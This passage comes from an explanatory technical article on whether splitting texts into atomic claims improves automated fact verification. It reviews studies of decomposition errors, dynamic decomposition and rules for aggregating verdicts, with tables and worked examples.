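| Omission | A claim that France cancelled visas because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron loses the cause |
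| Ambiguity | "The bacterium was discovered in 1882" doesn't specify which bacterium |
| Over-decomposition | An answer about a fighter jet produces "I am an AI language model" and several near-repeats |
| Altered meaning | A false claim that two Filipino leaders founded the World Bank becomes a list of statements that they did not |

In the last example, splitting turns a false claim into true facts, so an accurate verifier would accept the claim. The same error can occur in the visa example if France acted for another reason.

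"Missing logical relationships" is one of two kinds of omission in this scheme and covers causes, comparisons and contrasts. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o to estimate how common each type of error is, but they grouped all omissions together and gave no separate figure for lost relationships. VeriScore's prompt caused more omissions, and FActScore's caused more over-decomposition. People agreed with GPT-4o's judgements in 83% of a sample of 100 splits.

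Hu and colleagues then added a reflection step, in which a model looks for these errors and rewrites the list. The table shows balanced accuracy with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier.

| Dataset | Whole | FActScore split | After reflection | VeriScore split | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimDecomp | 58.43 | 58.06 | 58.56 | 59.37 | 59.91 |
| FELM | 65.28 | 57.86 | 66.95 | 67.28 | 68.30 |
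| BingChat | 54.59 | 49.93 | 56.72 | 54.20 | 55.20 |

Reflection reversed the entire loss caused by FActScore's prompt on FELM. After reflection, all six results were better than no splitting, but only by 0.1 to 3.0 points. FELM has 184 answers, so the 1.67-point advantage of the repaired FActScore splits is about three answers.

The prompt includes the visa claim as a worked example, and the corrected list restores Khan's criticism as the cause. The prompt also lets the model leave a text unsplit, so the results don't show how much of the recovery came from restoring relations and how much from splitting less.

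### Simpler questions against added noise

Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k. A whole text has complexity kₒ, and its parts have a lower average complexity k_d. The expected accuracies are

whole text: A(kₒ) × (1 − eᵣ)

split text: A(k_d) × (1 − E_d) × (1 − Eᵣ)

Here eᵣ is the chance that one search returns misleading evidence, Eᵣ is the accumulated effect of several searches, and E_d is the error from splitting. Splitting helps if the gain from simpler questions exceeds the extra error.

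Suppose one search causes an error 5% of the time, and splitting and repeated searches together cause one 20% of the time. If a weak verifier is 60% accurate on whole texts and 80% accurate on simpler ones, splitting would raise its overall accuracy from 57% to 64%. If a strong verifier is 85% accurate on whole texts and 90% accurate on simpler ones, splitting would lower its overall accuracy from about 81% to 72%.

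The formula is a simplification, since two errors can cancel out and leave the verdict correct. Hu and colleagues didn't measure either kind of noise, but they tested the idea indirectly by changing the length of the texts.

First, the researchers lengthened the WiCE claims by adding the preceding sentences from the same Wikipedia section. Splitting had reduced MiniCheck's accuracy by 3 to 9 points on the original claims, but it raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points on the longer texts. This weakly supports the theory, because MiniCheck was only 55.5% accurate on the longer texts before splitting, and the researchers kept the original labels even though an added sentence could have been unsupported.

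They also cut the FELM answers into shorter claims. All three splitting methods then did worse than no splitting, by 1.0 to 3.1 points.

The clearest evidence comes from a third test by Hu and colleagues. They combined one to nine sentences from BingChat and told GPT-4o exactly how many parts to produce. For a single sentence, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. They suggest keeping the number of parts below the number of sentences, at least for complex texts. FActScore's prompt produced far more parts than that, an average of 58 facts from each full BingChat answer.

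### Fitting the split to the verifier

If the best amount of splitting depends on the verifier, a program could learn how much to split for each one. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) call this dynamic decomposition in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*. They define a claim's atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of pieces of information in it, so a claim with one piece has an atomicity of 0 and a claim with four has an atomicity of 2. In their tests, one verifier was most confident on claims with one piece of information, and another on claims with four.

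Their method trains a small neural network to decide whether a claim needs further splitting. If it does, a language model cuts the claim in two and the network considers the parts in turn. The network's reward is the change in the verifier's confidence, which is the difference between the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false":

confidence = |P(true) − P(false)|

Lu and colleagues use confidence because nobody has labelled the newly created parts. Across their tests, it correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88).

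They compared the trained network with four fixed splitting methods on claims that combined two or four facts. They report that accuracy rose by 12 points for claims from PerplexityAI. They describe the improvement for claims from ChatGPT as negligible, but their detailed results show that accuracy fell. The table averages those results over three ways of prompting the verifier.

| Claims from | Fixed methods | Dynamic decomposition |
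|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI | 38% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 74% | 63% |

Lu and colleagues argue that the verifier was too weak for ChatGPT's more complex claims, so its confidence rose without its accuracy improving. Another possibility is that the new splits led it to accept more claims. On ChatGPT's four-fact claims, several fixed methods had exactly the same accuracy, 83.5%, which would happen if the verifier rejected every claim and 83.5% of them were false. The matching figure for PerplexityAI is 39.2%, so most of its claims seem to be true. Accepting more claims would then raise accuracy on PerplexityAI and lower it on ChatGPT.

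This comparison also has no result for unsplit claims, so it shows that the way a program splits text matters, but not whether splitting works better than leaving the text whole.

### How separate verdicts become one

A verifier can judge most facts correctly and still be wrong about the text, because the result also depends on how the verdicts on individual facts are combined. The strictest rule accepts a text only if every fact passes. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects each true fact with probability 0.05, independently of the others. A true text with four facts then passes with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. With nine facts, the probability falls to about 0.63.

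| Facts in the text | True texts accepted | Texts with one false fact rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 96% | 89% |
| 9 | 63% | 97% | 80% |

If the same verifier were right about 85% of whole texts, splitting would make its verdicts more accurate for a text with four facts and less accurate for one with nine. In practice, errors are often related, for example because one missing document affects several facts. True texts would then pass more often than these figures suggest.

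Other rules combine the verifier's scores. Suppose three facts score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and a text needs more than 0.5 to pass:

| Rule | Combined score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.63 | Accepted |
| Harmonic mean | 0.25 | Rejected |
| Minimum | 0.1 | Rejected |

The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so low scores pull it down sharply. Kamoi and colleagues chose it because the minimum score was too sensitive to single mistakes by the decomposer or the verifier. Hu and colleagues adopted it too.

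These scores could come from the report on the two factories. The claims giving each plant's cost would score 0.9, and "Plant B cost 30% more than plant A" would score 0.1 because the verifier checks it against one source at a time. Under the harmonic mean, that one low score is enough to get the report rejected, even though all three claims are correct.

The plain mean would accept the report, but it would also accept the version with the false "50% more" if that conclusion scored 0.1. Under any of these rules, the verdict is right for one report and wrong for the other, so balanced accuracy is 50%. Changing the aggregation rule can't help when the verifier gives the correct and incorrect conclusions the same score.

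The harmonic mean also becomes more lenient as the text gets longer. If one fact scores 0.1 and all the others score 0.9, a text with up to ten facts fails, but a text with 40 facts scores 0.75 and passes. If the verifier is more confident and gives the bad fact 0.01, the 40-fact text scores 0.28 and fails. Whether a text passes can therefore depend on how confident the verifier is.

Letting the verifier abstain may limit the damage. Akhter and colleagues mainly found that splitting helps only when each part has its own matching evidence, but they also found that abstentions harmed the overall verdict less than confident mistakes did. If the verifier has seen only one of the costs, "undecided" would be a better answer than "false" for the 30% conclusion. However, a rule that requires every fact to be supported would still reject the report.

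### Newer models

The comparisons so far use models from 2025 or earlier, and several of the verifiers are much older, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest. The pattern across weaker and stronger verifiers suggests that the strongest current models gain little from splitting short claims. It is less clear whether splitting helps with long research reports, which can be much more complex than anything in these datasets.

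Tests from 2026 don't settle whether splitting improves accuracy, because most use small models. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to check a claim by asking a series of questions about it. On nine datasets, the model's average balanced accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 86.8% for both a 32-billion-parameter baseline and a frontier model. A small model that splits claims can evidently check them well. But training also contributed to this result, and the result doesn't show whether the larger models would improve if they split claims too.

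Too little splitting also causes errors. Magomere and colleagues examined the mistakes of their trained 8-billion-parameter decomposer and found that it sometimes left a complex claim unsplit. The verifier then accepted the whole claim on evidence for only some of its parts.

Dey and Collomosse tested atomic splitting in 2026, also on small models, and got mixed results. No published test appears to compare whole and split texts using one of the strongest models of 2026 as the verifier.

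### What the datasets cannot show

None of these studies is known to report accuracy separately for inferential claims, and most of their datasets would make that difficult. *MiniCheck*'s datasets don't require a verifier to combine documents. Lu and colleagues built their longer claims by merging separate facts without adding any inference, so splitting those claims can't lose one.

WiCE's main results don't show whether splitting helps with claims inferred from several sources, because they combine all types of claim. Kamoi and colleagues judged that 68% of a sample of 50 claims needed some inference beyond paraphrase or calculation, but a single article can supply everything such an inference needs.

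WiCE also excludes claims that GPT-3.5 didn't split, because Kamoi and colleagues wanted to study complex claims. It would therefore probably have left out "Plant B cost 30% more than plant A", even though that claim needs two sources.

The labels can also hide a lost relation. In WiCE, a claim counts as supported if all its parts are supported. If the decomposer drops a "because", the label won't reflect it either, and a checker that also omits it appears to be right. Kamoi and colleagues reduced this risk in WiCE's development and test data by having workers look for missing information and then correcting the splits by hand. Hu and colleagues' labels for BingChat have a similar weakness. An answer counts as unsupported only if annotators refuted one of its individual claims, so a bad inference between two true claims could go unnoticed.

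ClaimDecomp is better in this respect because PolitiFact rates each political claim as a whole, so a claim that draws a false conclusion from true facts can get a low rating. Splitting made little difference to GPT-4o-mini on this dataset, with changes between −0.4 and +0.9 points. However, Hu and colleagues don't report which claims needed several sources.

Hu and colleagues' method would make claims inferred from several sources hard to study in any case. AlignScore and MiniCheck scored each text or part using only the single document that supported it best, so they would check a conclusion that needs two documents without one of its premises, whether or not the text was split.

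A small average change can also hide a large effect on a few claims. If 2% of texts depended on an inferential claim and splitting made every correct verdict on those texts wrong, overall accuracy would fall by at most two percentage points. Many differences between methods in these tests are about that size.
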